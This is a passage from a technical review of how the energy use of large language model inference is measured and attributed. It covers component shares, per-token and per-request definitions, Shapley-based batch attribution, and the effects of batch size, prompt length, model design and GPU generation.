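The best-known early measurement of inference gives very different shares. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) describes running BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, on a Google Cloud machine with 16 A100 GPUs. Over about 18 days, it answered 230,768 requests as they arrived, one at a time, and used 914 kWh, or about 4 Wh per request. According to the energy tracker CodeCarbon, GPUs used 75.3% of this energy, memory 22.7% and the CPU 2%.

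The memory share is almost certainly wrong. At 558 requests an hour, the run lasted about 414 hours, so 207 kWh for memory means an average of 500 watts. CodeCarbon's old rule of 3 watts per 8 gigabytes gives that result for a machine with about 1,330 gigabytes, and Google's rental machine with 16 A100s has 1,360, so the figure looks calculated from the memory's size. The newer rule of 5 watts per module would give less than 100 watts.

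The CPU share looks too low. It works out to 45 watts, far below what Luo and colleagues' two CPUs drew even under light load. It may be the constant that CodeCarbon uses when it can't read the CPU's counters and doesn't recognise the processor.

The same study's result for energy used while waiting for requests is more reliable. In ten-minute periods with almost no requests, the machine still used about 0.28 kWh, equivalent to 1.7 kilowatts. Its average over the whole run was 2.2 kilowatts, so Luccioni and colleagues concluded that about 75% of the energy went on keeping the model in memory, ready to answer. Both power figures include the same 500-watt estimate for memory, which may be too high, but without it the waiting share would still be about 70%.

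Idle machines account for only 10% of Google's total because its system moves models between machines as demand changes, and because many users share each machine. BLOOM ran on its own machine and received one request every six or seven seconds. Its sixteen GPUs drew between 78 and 171 watts each, though each was rated for 400.

Luccioni and colleagues also measured idle power more directly, by switching on in stages the French supercomputer where they trained the model. With the servers off, the network, storage and cooling drew 27 kilowatts. Turning the servers on without running anything added 64 kilowatts, and training added another 109, so only 54.5% of the total power depended on the training. Researchers can rarely make this measurement on a commercial service, because it means taking the machines out of use.

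### Why CPU and DRAM share a row

Google reports CPU and DRAM together because its readings come from the host tray's power supply, which feeds both. Its figure must therefore also include the rest of the tray, such as network cards and disks. When others combine CPU and DRAM, the reason is usually the processor's energy counters. Some processors have no DRAM counter. Where there is one, CodeCarbon leaves it out of its CPU figure by default to avoid counting memory twice, but other tools add it in.

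CPUs and memory both belong to the host, so combining them doesn't change the total, but it hides which one uses the energy. In Luo and colleagues' measurements, the CPUs used 24 times as much energy as the DRAM, so almost any saving in the combined row would have to come from the CPUs, for example by choosing ones with fewer cores or setting them to draw less power when they are mostly idle. A reader who took BLOOM's 22.7% figure for memory at face value would try to save energy by buying less memory instead.

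The split may matter more in future because some serving software moves parts of the KV cache from GPU memory to DRAM to keep more conversations open. This could raise DRAM's share, and a combined figure wouldn't show the change.

A low DRAM share also doesn't mean moving the model's weights takes little energy, because they sit in the GPU's own memory, usually HBM, whose energy counts in the GPU row.

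### When one part waits for another

A component table shows which hardware used the energy, but a different component may have caused that use. For example, Chung and colleagues found a bottleneck in the CPU's preparation of images and video. They compared a text model, Qwen 3 8B, with its image-and-video version, Qwen 3 VL 8B, on one B200 GPU. The batch was much smaller with images and smaller still with video. A shortage of GPU memory would have filled the KV cache, but the cache was emptier than with text, which points to the CPU instead.

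Across the three model sizes compared, picture requests used 1.1 to 5.2 times as much GPU energy per token as text requests, and video requests used 1.3 to 15 times as much. This is partly because the CPU is slow, and partly because the model has to run an extra component that turns the image tiles into tokens, which take up memory.

The waiting costs static power. Take again the GPU with 300 watts of static power and 400 watts of dynamic power. Suppose it needs two seconds to process a batch of pictures, while the CPU needs five seconds to prepare the next one. For each batch, the GPU works for two seconds at 700 watts and waits for three at 300:

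2 × 700 + 3 × 300 = 2,300 joules

The GPU uses 900 of these joules while it waits for the CPU. They appear in the GPU row, but a faster CPU would remove them. A GPU that is twice as fast at the same power would work for one second, wait for four and use 1,900 joules. That is a saving of 17%, compared with the 50% that the chip's specifications suggest.

A GPU may also have to wait for another to finish. Chung and colleagues found this with Qwen3 Coder 480B, a programming model spread over several GPUs. Because of a limitation in the serving software at the time, each GPU running one version of the model handled its own conversations for part of the work. Some GPUs got much longer conversations than others, and those that finished early drew static power while they waited for the slowest.

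Low GPU utilization can also raise the CPU energy per token. When Luo and colleagues ran mathematics problems on their server one at a time, it produced about 48 tokens a second, because a single request cannot use the GPUs fully. The CPUs still drew their usual 340 watts or so, which came to 7 joules per token, about 30 times the 0.23 joules measured in busy chat serving. The higher figure in the CPU row comes from the CPUs drawing power while they waited for the GPUs, not from mathematics needing more CPU work.

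### Arithmetic and memory traffic inside the GPU

The GPU's own share can be divided again. NVML gives one reading for the whole board, so the division has to come from a model. Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, use

E_GPU = a·C + e·Q

C is the number of arithmetic operations and Q is the number of bits that move between the HBM and the chip. For the H100, a is 0.52 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation and e is 11.68 picojoules per bit. Both values come from earlier small-scale tests of the chip. Fetching one 16-bit number from HBM takes 187 picojoules, as much as about 360 operations.

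Counting the operations is easy, since they grow in proportion to the number of weights and tokens. Traffic is harder to count. It has three parts:

- reading the model's weights
- writing new entries to the KV cache
- reading the cache back for every new token

The last part grows fastest. Each new token has to read the entries of all the tokens before it, so with T_in tokens of prompt and T_out tokens of reply, the number of entries read is

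T_out × T_in + T_out × (T_out − 1) ÷ 2

For a 100-token prompt, a 500-token reply takes 174,750 reads and a 1,000-token reply takes 599,500, about 3.4 times as many. Vartziotis and colleagues find that arithmetic uses most of the energy in short and moderate replies, and that these reads take a growing share in long ones.

That conclusion depends on how they calibrated the formula. They started with measured energy per request from another study, by Caravaca and colleagues. They subtracted the calculated arithmetic and KV cache energy and treated the remainder as the energy of reading the weights. From that they worked out what fraction of the weights each request must have read. They then adjusted two more factors, for inefficient memory access, until the predictions came close to the measurements.

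The finished formula predicts the energy of a request with 500 tokens in and 500 out:

| Model size | Predicted | Measured | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 0.012 Wh | 0.009 Wh | 27% |
| 24 billion | 0.032 Wh | 0.026 Wh | 23% |
| 70 billion | 0.171 Wh | 0.179 Wh | 5% |
| 72 billion | 0.171 Wh | 0.233 Wh | 27% |

The measured column comes from the same study as the calibration data, so this test is weaker than it looks. An error of up to 27% is acceptable when comparing models of very different sizes. The split between arithmetic and memory is much less certain, for two reasons.

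The formula assumes six operations per weight for every token, the usual figure for training, which runs the model forwards and then backwards. Inference only runs it forwards and needs about two, a multiplication and an addition. With two operations per weight, the estimated energy for arithmetic in the 70-billion-weight model would fall from 218 joules per request to 73.

The other difficulty is the energy used to read the model's weights. Reading all 70 billion once moves 1.12 trillion bits and uses 13 joules. A 500-token reply takes about 500 passes, so a request running alone would use some 6,500 joules (1.8 Wh) just to read the weights, ten times the predicted total. The calibrated formula allows enough energy for only about a quarter of one full read over the whole request, which would make sense if some 2,000 requests shared each pass. But the paper describes its workload as a single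 request and accounts for batching only through the calibrated factor. An overestimate of arithmetic and an underestimate of weight traffic can cancel out in the total, so fitting the formula to the total cannot reveal these errors.

The formula also has no term for time. A GPU waiting for its CPU does no arithmetic and moves no data, so the formula gives it zero energy use, but in Chung and colleagues' results, waiting accounts for a large part of the energy used. Any static power in the measurements ends up in the fitted factors.

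### Dividing by parts of the model

*Dissecting Transformers* (Jain, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) divides the GPU's energy among the parts of the model instead of the parts of the machine, using a method called CLEAR. A language model is a stack of layers, and each has an attention block, which relates the current token to earlier ones, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token separately. Each block runs for only 10 to 100 microseconds, far too briefly for the GPU's sensor to measure. CLEAR therefore records the numbers that enter each block during one pass through the model and feeds them back into that block up to 10,000 times in a row. It reads the energy before and after, then divides the difference by the number of repetitions. Jain and colleagues repeated each test 20 times. In nearly all cases, the parts added up to more than 90% of the energy of the whole model.

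In GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, the feed-forward block used about 1.05 joules per layer for a 128-token prompt, while attention used 0.10. But attention used the most energy per arithmetic operation in the models compared, probably because it moves more data per operation. Counting operations alone would therefore understate its energy use.

Their figures also show a fixed amount of energy per pass that the formula a·C + e·Q leaves out. One pass through GPT-OSS 20B used 18.4 joules for an 8-token prompt and 28.8 joules for a 128-token prompt, which is only 56% more energy for 16 times as many tokens. A straight line through those two points gives a fixed amount of nearly 18 joules per pass, plus about 0.09 joules per token.

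Jain and colleagues used workstation cards and mostly short prompts, and generated only one token per run. Their energy shares therefore apply to prefill rather than the long decode phase, which uses most of the energy in ordinary chat.

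## How energy per token and per request are defined

Energy totals are hard to compare until they are divided by the work done, usually counted in tokens or requests. Researchers define energy per token in several ways, and the results for the same request can differ by a factor of 40.

### Energy per token

In a hypothetical request with a 4,000-token prompt, prefill uses 200 joules and decode uses 0.5 joules per output token. As before, T_in and T_out are the numbers of input and output tokens.

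| Definition | Formula | 100-token reply | 1,000-token reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per request | E_prefill + E_decode | 250 J | 700 J |
| Total energy per output token | E_total ÷ T_out | 2.5 J | 0.7 J |
| Total energy per token of either kind | E_total ÷ (T_in + T_out) | 0.06 J | 0.14 J |
| Energy per input token | E_prefill ÷ T_in | 0.05 J | 0.05 J |
| Decode energy per output token | E_decode ÷ T_out | 0.5 J | 0.5 J |

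Many benchmarks divide total energy by the number of output tokens. *The One Token Model* (Francois, 2026) builds a monitoring system for research computing on this ratio. The ratio's weakness is that it includes the energy used to read the prompt but not the prompt's tokens. The 2.5 joules in the table are mostly the energy used to read a long prompt, divided among the few tokens of a short reply.

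The Boettiger Lab divides energy by the total number of input and output tokens, because the GPU uses energy on both. It notes that one reply from an AI agent can involve tens of thousands of input tokens, and estimates that counting only output tokens would make its per-token figures 10 to 20 times higher. But energy per token, counting both kinds, changes with the mix of input and output. In the table, it more than doubles with the longer reply, although no individual token takes more energy.

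Separate values for input and output avoid both problems. Vartziotis and colleagues define them as in the last two rows, and warn that both can change for the same model, depending on prompt length, batching, hardware and serving software.

An input token normally takes much less energy than an output token, because prefill handles the prompt's tokens together. The Boettiger Lab cites 32,500 measurements in which output tokens took 10 to 30 times as much energy as input tokens. Vartziotis and colleagues' simplified formula, meant for models whose design is unknown, instead gives an input token 1.2 times the energy of an output token for short prompts and four times for prompts above 10,240 tokens. It therefore probably greatly overestimates the energy used by long prompts.

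Separate values for prefill and decode are also harder to measure. Niu and colleagues label power readings as prefill or decode, which works when the GPU does one phase at a time. But a busy server often reads one user's prompt while it writes other users' replies, and a single power reading can't be divided between the two.

### Fixed and variable energy

The longer reply in the table takes less energy per output token and more energy in total. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues explain this with a formula for a batch of B requests, each with a reply of N tokens:

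E_batch = E_fixed + N × E_step

The fixed part covers prefill and setting up the reply. E_step is the energy of one more pass through the model, which produces one token for every request in the batch. Dividing E_batch by B, the number of requests, gives the energy per request, and dividing it by B × N, the total number of output tokens, gives the energy per output token. A longer reply spreads the fixed part over more tokens but requires more passes.

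The measurements used Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, on an H200 GPU. The batch held 16 requests, each with a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. The second and fourth rows were calculated by dividing values in the other rows.

| | 10-token replies | 512-token replies |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of the batch | 1,190 J | 5,930 J |
| Energy per request | 74 J | 371 J |
| Energy per output token | 7.46 J | 0.72 J |
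| Energy per token of either kind | 0.018 J | 0.080 J |

With longer replies, energy per output token fell by 90%, but energy per request rose fivefold. Energy per token, counting both input and output tokens, rose more than fourfold. Two people with the same readings could therefore disagree about whether longer replies are more efficient. Only the first two rows show how much electricity the GPU used.

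The straight-line formula is approximate. When Vellaisamy and colleagues fitted it to replies of 10, 128 and 512 tokens, its estimates for the shortest replies differed from measured energy by as much as 39%. It also fails for very long replies, because every pass reads a growing KV cache. With Llama 3.2 3B and a batch of 16 requests, energy per output token was 0.34 joules for 128-token replies and 1.6 joules for 8,192-token replies.

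### Energy per request

A request can be a one-line question or a fifty-page contract, so an energy figure per request needs to state the request's length. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) measures energy per completed request with a given number of input and output tokens. It estimates how long prefill and decode take for those token counts and multiplies that time by the power of the equipment allocated to the request. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* criticises reports that give one figure for an average query, because the average hides the variation in length.

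*GreenPassport* (2026) estimates the carbon emissions of requests served in other countries. In its tests, assuming one fixed value for every response gave a median error of 212% against measured GPU energy, compared with 23% for the method's own formula, which is calibrated on published measurements. The tests covered different models and chips, so differences in response length explain only part of the larger error.

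Models also differ in how much they write. Given the same prompts, Mistral Large's replies were on average 36% longer than those of Mixtral 8×7B, another model from the French company Mistral. A model can therefore use less energy per token than another and still use more per response, so *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports energy mainly per complete response.

A complete response may also be wrong. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis lists energy per successful query as a separate measure in *Energy per token*, a definition it publishes with its InferenceX benchmark. In Vellaisamy and colleagues' tests on 500 mathematics problems, the open model Qwen3-8B used 317 joules per request on an H100 with a limit of 64 reasoning tokens, and got 26% right. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it used 2,351 joules and got 69% right. Energy per request rose more than sevenfold,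 but energy per correct answer rose less than threefold, from about 1,200 to 3,400 joules.

### Measuring in the steady state

Requests on a real server start and finish at different times, so no pair of sensor readings brackets exactly one of them. The ML.ENERGY benchmark gets round this by measuring an average:

1. Submit all the test requests at once, so that a queue forms.
2. Wait until the batch reaches the largest size the server allows. This begins the steady state, which lasts until the queue can no longer keep the batch full.
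3. Divide the GPU energy used during the steady state by the number of tokens generated in it.
4. Multiply by the average number of output tokens per request.

As a formula:

energy per request = (E_steady ÷ tokens_steady) × average output tokens per request

The benchmark leaves out the beginning and end of the run because the batch is partly empty then and each token takes more energy. For image and video models, all the items in a batch start and finish together, so Chung and colleagues simply divide the batch's energy by the number of images or videos in it.

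Chung and colleagues tested Qwen 3 32B on a B200. Chat replies averaged 627 tokens at 0.151 joules per token, or 95 joules per response. Answers to science questions averaged 7,035 tokens at 0.312 joules per token, or about 2,192 joules per response. The science answers used about twice as much energy per token as the chat replies and 23 times as much per response.

The steady-state method counts the energy of reading prompts in the energy per output token, so test requests with long prompts give a higher figure even if writing the replies takes no more energy. The method also measures a server at full load. A service whose batches are half empty at night uses more energy per token, and the GPU figure omits idle machines, the host and cooling. For a given chip and batch limit, the steady-state figure is therefore close to the least energy per token that a real service would use.

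### Tokens per second per watt

Data centre operators often turn the ratio over and count tokens per second per watt. One watt is one joule per second, so this is the same as tokens per joule:

tokens per second per watt = 1 ÷ joules per token

Qwen 3 32B uses 0.151 joules per token in chat, which is equivalent to 6.6 tokens per second per watt, or 6.6 million tokens per second from a megawatt of GPU power. Tokens per second per watt is a useful measure for operators who can get only limited power from the grid. According to SemiAnalysis, power often limits new deployments more than capital does.

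The power in this ratio can be defined in different ways. SemiAnalysis distinguishes provisioned power (the facility's power budget, including cooling and power delivery) from the power that the chips' sensors record during a test. The two give different results for the same tokens. Liu et al. (2026) ask anyone who publishes joules per token to state whether the figure covers the chip, server, rack or facility. They also ask for the required answer quality and the maximum delay, since a server that must reply quickly cannot fill its batches.

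People outside a company have to estimate the power. *Token Arena* (2026), which compares commercial AI services, takes the chip's rated power, adjusts it for load and PUE, and divides by the tokens per second. The adjustment for load matters because chips seldom draw their rated power. Chung and colleagues found that estimates from rated power were nearly always higher than measurements, in the worst case by a factor of 4.1.

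Power and speed must also be measured over the same set of requests. Suppose a server draws 5,000 watts while 100 users each receive 50 tokens a second. It produces 5,000 tokens a second, so each token takes 1 joule. Dividing the server's power by the speed that one user sees would wrongly give 100 joules per token.

### Dividing a batch among its requests

The steady-state method gives the average request. For one particular user's request, the choice of rule for dividing the batch can change the answer several times over. Consider three invented requests that start together:

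- A is a short question, with 200 input and 150 output tokens.
- B asks for an essay, with 200 input and 600 output tokens.
- C asks for a summary of a long document, with 4,000 input and 150 output tokens.

Suppose each pass through the model uses 1 joule to fetch the weights, however many requests share it. Each input token uses another 0.05 joules and each output token another 0.2. The tokens then use 40 joules for request A, 130 for B and 230 for C, or 400 in total. The longest reply needs 600 passes, so the batch uses 600 joules to fetch the weights and 1,000 joules in all. Served one at a time, the requests would use 190, 730 and 380 joules, or 1,300 in all.

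| Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 333 J | 333 J | 333 J | 1,000 J |
| By tokens, input and output | 66 J | 151 J | 783 J | 1,000 J |
| By time spent in decode | 167 J | 667 J | 167 J | 1,000 J |
| By energy when served alone | 146 J | 562 J | 292 J | 1,000 J |
| Leave-one-out | 40 J | 580 J | 230 J | 850 J |
| Shapley value | 90 J | 630 J | 280 J | 1,000 J |

Splitting the energy equally doesn't account for the size of each request. Splitting it by tokens gives C most of the energy, because its 4,000 input tokens count the same as output tokens even though each uses less energy. Splitting it by decode time gives A and C the same amount, which doesn't account for the long document.

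Leave-one-out assigns each request the energy the server would have saved without it. Without A, the server would still need 600 passes for B's essay, so it would save only A's own 40 joules. The savings for the three requests add up to 850 joules. The other 150 joules were used to fetch the weights for the first 150 passes. The server would need those passes whichever single request was removed, so leave-one-out assigns that energy to no request.

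The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation, closes this gap. It takes every order in which the requests could join the batch, works out how much energy each one adds on joining, and averages the results. Three requests have six possible orders. A comes first in two of them and adds 190 joules. In the other four, another request already needs at least as many passes, and A adds 40:

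(2 × 190 + 4 × 40) ÷ 6 = 90 joules

In effect, the three requests split the energy of the first 150 passes equally, and B is assigned all the energy of the other 450. The shares always add up to the total, identical requests get identical shares, and a request that adds no energy gets a share of zero. Economists have used the same method to set airport landing fees.

The calculation is difficult because it requires measuring the energy of every possible combination of requests. Three requests have 7 combinations, eight have 255, and a hundred have about 1.3 × 10^30.

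Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) did this calculation for real batches of eight requests in *JouleShare*, a separate study from the one of the two-GPU Blackwell server. They replayed all 255 combinations of the requests in each batch on a GPU, recorded its power every 100 milliseconds, and subtracted the power it drew when idle. They made 40,800 measurements across four models and four kinds of request. Serving eight requests together took 1,989 joules on average, compared with 8,532 joules for serving them one at a time.

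They then compared simpler rules with the measured Shapley values. The table gives the share of a batch's energy that each rule assigned to the wrong requests, which is half the error figure they report.

| Rule | All requests start together | Requests arrive half a second apart |
|---|---|---|
| By tokens, input and output | 22% | 23% |
| By energy when served alone | 8% | 10% |
| Formula trained on Shapley values | 6% | 9% |

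Dividing energy by tokens worked fairly well for ordinary chat, misallocating 5% to 8% of the energy when the requests started together. It did worst when one batch mixed short and very long prompts. In the most extreme case, a batch that used 3,601 joules included a request with 8,254 input tokens and a 377-token reply. That request's share was 2,528 joules by tokens and 975 by the Shapley value. Another request in the batch had 39 input tokens and a reply of nearly the same length, and its Shapley value was 533 joules. The extra 8,215 input tokens therefore added about 440 joules, or 0.05 joules each, while each output token used about 1.4. This supports measurements showing that output tokens use far more energy than input tokens, and counts against the assumption in Vartziotis and colleagues' simplified formula.

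The trained formula uses only token counts, so an operator could run it on live traffic. Most of its advantage comes from treating input and output tokens separately. When Luo and colleagues merged them into one total, its error on unseen models tripled. Training on Shapley measurements also mattered. When they instead fitted one rate for input and one for output to whole-batch energy, the resulting formula did little better than dividing by tokens.

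These tests used models of at most 14 billion weights on a single GPU. A test on a sample of the combinations, with batches of 16, found about the same error for dividing by tokens, but production batches can hold hundreds of requests. Luo and colleagues did not test equal shares, division by time or leave-one-out. They subtract idle power, arguing that the GPU draws it whichever requests run, so it should not be attributed to any of them. A company that reports its whole footprint still has to account for that energy.

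### Average and marginal energy

The average energy of a request is the total energy divided by the number of requests. The marginal energy is the extra energy the server uses for one more request, or the energy it saves if a user doesn't send that request. The leave-one-out method calculates marginal energy. The average suits a company reporting its footprint or a customer comparing two services. The marginal figure suits a person deciding whether to send one more prompt to a server that is already running.

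The average energy per request in a batch can be much higher than the energy each extra request adds. In Vellaisamy and colleagues' measurements of Llama 3.2 1B with 512-token prompts and replies, a single request used about 1,120 joules and a batch of 16 used about 1,600. The batch averaged about 100 joules per request, but the fifteen added requests increased the total by only about 32 joules each.

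Marginal energy per token can also be higher than the average. In the same study, eight prompts of 2,048 tokens, each with a one-token reply, took 191 joules on an H100, and eight prompts of 4,096 tokens took 687. The added input tokens used 0.030 joules each, compared with an average of 0.021 over all the tokens in the longer prompts. The test used a basic implementation of attention, and energy would probably rise less with faster ones.

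The gap between average and marginal energy per token is widest when a machine is lightly used. The Boettiger Lab estimates that a hypothetical commercial-scale model on 24 H100s would draw 5,400 watts when idle. Processing 40 input tokens and generating one output token each second would add only 26 watts. The average energy would then be 132 joules per token and the marginal energy 0.6 joules. A real commercial service shares its GPUs among many users, so its average would be much lower.

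The lab's dashboard gives two figures for energy per token. One includes all the energy a model uses while loaded, and the other includes only the energy used in minutes when the model processes more than five tokens a second. The lab calls the second figure marginal, but it includes the GPU's static power during those minutes, so it is an average for busy periods.

Average energy per token over a period is the total energy divided by the total tokens, and averaging the per-minute figures can give a very different result. Suppose a GPU draws 300 watts for one minute at 5 tokens a second, then 600 watts for the next minute at 3,000 tokens a second. It uses 60 joules per token in the first minute and 0.2 in the second, and the mean of the two is about 30. Dividing total energy by total tokens gives 0.3 joules, which is what the GPU used per token. The lab's dashboard therefore divides totals.

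Marginal energy for one prompt also understates the effect of a large change. If a company adds an AI feature for millions of people, it has to run more servers, which add static power, spare capacity and cooling. An average that includes idle machines and the building's overhead is then a better estimate of the effect.

### Cached input, hidden reasoning and tokenizers

Servers often keep the KV cache of a conversation's earlier turns to avoid processing the old text again. SemiAnalysis reports a cache hit rate above 95% in its benchmark for AI agents. Suppose an agent sends 20,000 input tokens, of which 19,000 are already in the cache, and gets a 500-token reply. At 0.05 joules per new input token and 0.5 per output token, the request uses 300 joules. That is 0.015 joules per token counting the cached tokens, or 0.2 without them. Anyone reporting energy per token therefore has to state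 which tokens they count. Cached tokens also use some energy, since the GPU still has to store and read them.

Reasoning models write long working notes that the user may never see, so counting only the visible tokens underestimates the energy a request uses. If a model writes 1,800 hidden tokens and a 200-token answer at 0.5 joules per token, it uses 1,000 joules, but multiplying only the visible tokens by 0.5 gives 100 joules. Agents add hidden requests as well as hidden tokens, so their energy is better measured per task.

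Finally, the amount of text in a token varies between models. Each family of models has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and some need more tokens for the same passage. If two models write the same answer, one might use 500 joules for 1,000 tokens and the other 550 joules for 1,250 tokens. The second model uses less energy per token (0.44 joules against 0.50) but 10% more energy for the same answer.

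In their hardware tests, Vellaisamy and colleagues fix the exact length of every prompt and reply, filling the prompts with random tokens. This makes chips and batch sizes easier to compare, but it doesn't account for how many tokens each model needs for real text. To compare models for a particular use, it is safer to give them the same prompts and measure the energy per complete answer.

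## What raises or lowers the energy per token

The energy per token depends on how much work the GPU does for each token and on how many tokens share the static power it draws while switched on. Most of the factors in this section affect both.

Most of the controlled comparisons come from Chung and colleagues, who tested 1,858 combinations of model, task, batch size and hardware on Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the B200. Their figures cover only the GPUs, at full load.

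### Batch size

The invented server in the previous section used 1 joule per pass to fetch the weights and 0.2 joules for each output token. Ignoring the prompt, a request served alone uses 1.2 joules per output token. This falls to 0.33 joules in a batch of 8, 0.22 in a batch of 64 and 0.20 in a batch of 512. Most of the saving is reached by a batch of 8, and larger batches cannot bring the figure below 0.2 joules.

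Chung and colleagues measured three- to fivefold reductions that follow a similar curve, but the curve flattens at different batch sizes for different models. For Qwen 3 Coder 30B, running on one B200, energy per token stopped falling much at around 512 requests. For DeepSeek R1, a far larger model running on eight B200s, it was still falling at the largest batch that fitted in memory.

The measured gain also depends on the starting batch size. Niu and colleagues tested batches of 32 to 1,024 requests and found a two- to threefold difference in energy per token between the smallest and largest. For the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, going from 32 to 256 requests saved about 25%.

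The gain from processing requests together is much larger when the comparison starts from a single request. Caravaca, Cuevas and Cuevas (2025), in *From Prompts to Power*, report the 32,500 GPU measurements that the Boettiger Lab cites. They ran Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open model with 405 billion weights, on 16 A100s, with prompts and replies of 300 tokens each. One request took 15.4 seconds and used 21.7 Wh. A hundred requests sent together took 29.4 seconds and used 60.4 Wh, or 0.6 Wh each, which is 36 times less. The figures for the hundred requests imply an average of 462 watts per GPU, above the A100's 400-watt rating, so either the reported energy is somewhat too high or the reported time is too short, but an error of that size hardly affects the comparison.

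Larger batches make each user wait longer, so operators have to choose how much speed to give up to save energy. In earlier tests on A100s and H100s, Chung and colleagues looked for the setting that used the least energy for Llama 3.1 8B while taking no more than 100 milliseconds per token, or about 7.5 words a second, which is fast enough for most readers. That setting took 77 milliseconds per token and used 44% less energy per reply than the fastest setting.

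An operator can also set the batch limit too high, so that the KV cache fills the GPU's memory and the server has to suspend some requests. The server can delete their cache and recompute it later, or copy it to the host's DRAM and back. With Mistral Nemo, a model with 12 billion weights, copying consistently used less GPU energy than recomputing. Energy per reply generally rose as the server became more overloaded.

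### Long prompts and the memory they take up

Longer prompts raise energy use because the GPU has more text to process and because they take up more of the KV cache, which leaves room for fewer requests at once.

Caravaca and colleagues measured the energy used to process prompts by varying prompt length and reply length separately on an A100. On average across their models, raising the prompt from 100 to 900 tokens, with a 100-token reply, multiplied the energy per request by 2.2, while raising the reply from 100 to 900 tokens multiplied it by 11. The extra output tokens therefore used about eight times as much energy as the same number of extra input tokens.

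The memory effect is harder to see in a single request. When Caravaca and colleagues ran Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, on two L4s (low-power data centre GPUs), a 50,000-token prompt used only 3.25 times as much energy as a 300-token prompt. But once prompts were long enough to fill the KV cache, sending several requests together saved almost no energy per request.

Niu and colleagues tested ten models with prompts of up to 10,000 tokens. Energy per token roughly tripled between 2,000 and 10,000 input tokens for Llama 3 70B and rose less for models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Niu and colleagues attribute the rise to prefill and treat the work for each output token as constant. That leaves out the KV cache, which the GPU rereads for every output token, and the smaller batches that fit in memory when prompts are longer. Their server's four H100s together had 376 gigabytes of memory,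 of which the model's weights took 140. At a third of a megabyte of KV cache per token, the rest could hold about 360 prompts of 2,000 tokens but only 72 of 10,000.

Because memory matters so much, a model's design can affect its energy use more than its size does. Chung and colleagues compared Phi-3 Mini, which has 3.8 billion weights, with Phi-3 Small, which has 7 billion. Mini stores a separate key and value for each of its attention heads (the parallel units that relate tokens to one another), while in Small several heads share them. Mini's KV cache takes three times as much memory, so Mini could not run such large batches. At large batch sizes Small used less energy per reply, despite being the larger model.

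### Model size and mixture of experts

On a server with four H100s, Niu and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B used 7.3 times as much energy per token as the version with 1 billion weights. The larger model has 70 times as many weights, so it used about a tenth as much energy per weight. Niu and colleagues call the trend "super-linear" and say that energy rises faster than the number of weights, but in these measurements it rose more slowly.

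The small model, with 1 billion weights, probably looks inefficient because it uses little of the server's computing capacity. The GPUs, CPUs and fans draw much of their power whatever the model's size.

Caravaca and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of size by changing one feature of a model at a time. When they added or removed layers in Gemma 7B and Llama 3 70B, energy changed in proportion. The exception was the full 80-layer Llama on two A100s, where the weights left room for only about 18,000 tokens of KV cache. Energy did not change in proportion to layer width. A version of Gemma with narrow layers and 2.8 billion weights used almost the same energy as an even narrower one with 1.1 billion.

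Across the models tested, the number of weights explained only about half of the variation in energy per request. Meta's OPT-2.7B and Google's Gemma 2B are nearly the same size, but OPT used more than twice as much energy for the same request on the same GPU. OPT has 32 layers and Gemma has 18.

Energy per token depends even less on model size in mixture-of-experts models, which divide parts of each layer into many blocks, called experts, and run only a few of them for each token. Qwen 3 30B A3B has 30 billion weights and uses about 3 billion per token. Qwen 3 32B is a dense model, meaning it uses all its weights for every token. In tests by Chung and colleagues, it used 3.56 times as much energy per token as Qwen 3 30B A3B.

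That is a large saving, but it is smaller than the difference in weights used per token, which is more than tenfold. All the experts still have to be held in GPU memory, whichever ones the model uses. This matters more for Qwen 3 235B A22B. It uses 22 billion weights per token, fewer than the dense 32B model, but takes more energy per token because it needs more GPUs to hold all its weights.

Running the experts also takes extra energy. In *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations*, Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2025) compared the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE with OLMo 1B, a dense model with about as many active weights. OLMoE used as much as 54% more energy. They traced this to the routine that runs the experts, which was 20% slower than ordinary matrix multiplication for a single request and 63% slower for a batch of eight. OLMoE still used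 much less energy than a dense model with the same total number of weights.

### GPU generation

Chung and colleagues compared the B200 with the H100, using the most efficient setting on each chip within the same limit on the delay between tokens. The B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons on language models, with a median saving of 35%. For image generators, the median saving was 15%.

The B200 used between 82% less and 53% more energy than the H100, and it did worst when the delay had to be short. At a limit of 50 milliseconds per token, two H100s could run Qwen 3 30B A3B with 128 requests at once, while a single B200 could handle only 64. Chung and colleagues say the H100s used 53% less energy in this case. That would mean the B200 used more than twice as much, which is outside their own range, so they probably mean that the B200 used 53% more.

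The B200 has 180 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, so some of the B200's advantage in energy per token comes from larger batches and from fitting a model on fewer GPUs, not from more efficient circuits.

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the operations leading chips perform per joule have doubled about every two years. If energy per token fell at the same rate, it would halve in that time, so a 35% saving falls short. Arithmetic is not the main limit in decode, so faster arithmetic circuits help less than their specifications suggest. Chung and colleagues also found this in earlier tests, where the A100 and H100 used comparable amounts of energy to run Llama 3.1 8B.

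S&P Global reports that Nvidia claims its new Vera Rubin platform delivers ten times the performance per watt of Blackwell, the B200's generation. Each Rubin GPU draws up to 2.3 kilowatts, about twice as much as a Blackwell GPU. Measurements on the B200 suggest the gain will vary widely with the model, the batch size and the speed users expect.

The memory limit also makes capping the GPU's power, a popular way to save energy, less effective. Fraunhofer IIS's *Rethinking the Energy Bill of Large Language Model Inference* reports that caps from 280 to 700 watts left energy use unchanged during decode and changed speed by less than 3%. The chip was drawing less than the lowest cap because its computing cores spent over 88% of the time waiting for data. A cap could still matter during prefill or with very large batches, when the GPU draws more power.

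### Spreading a model over several GPUs

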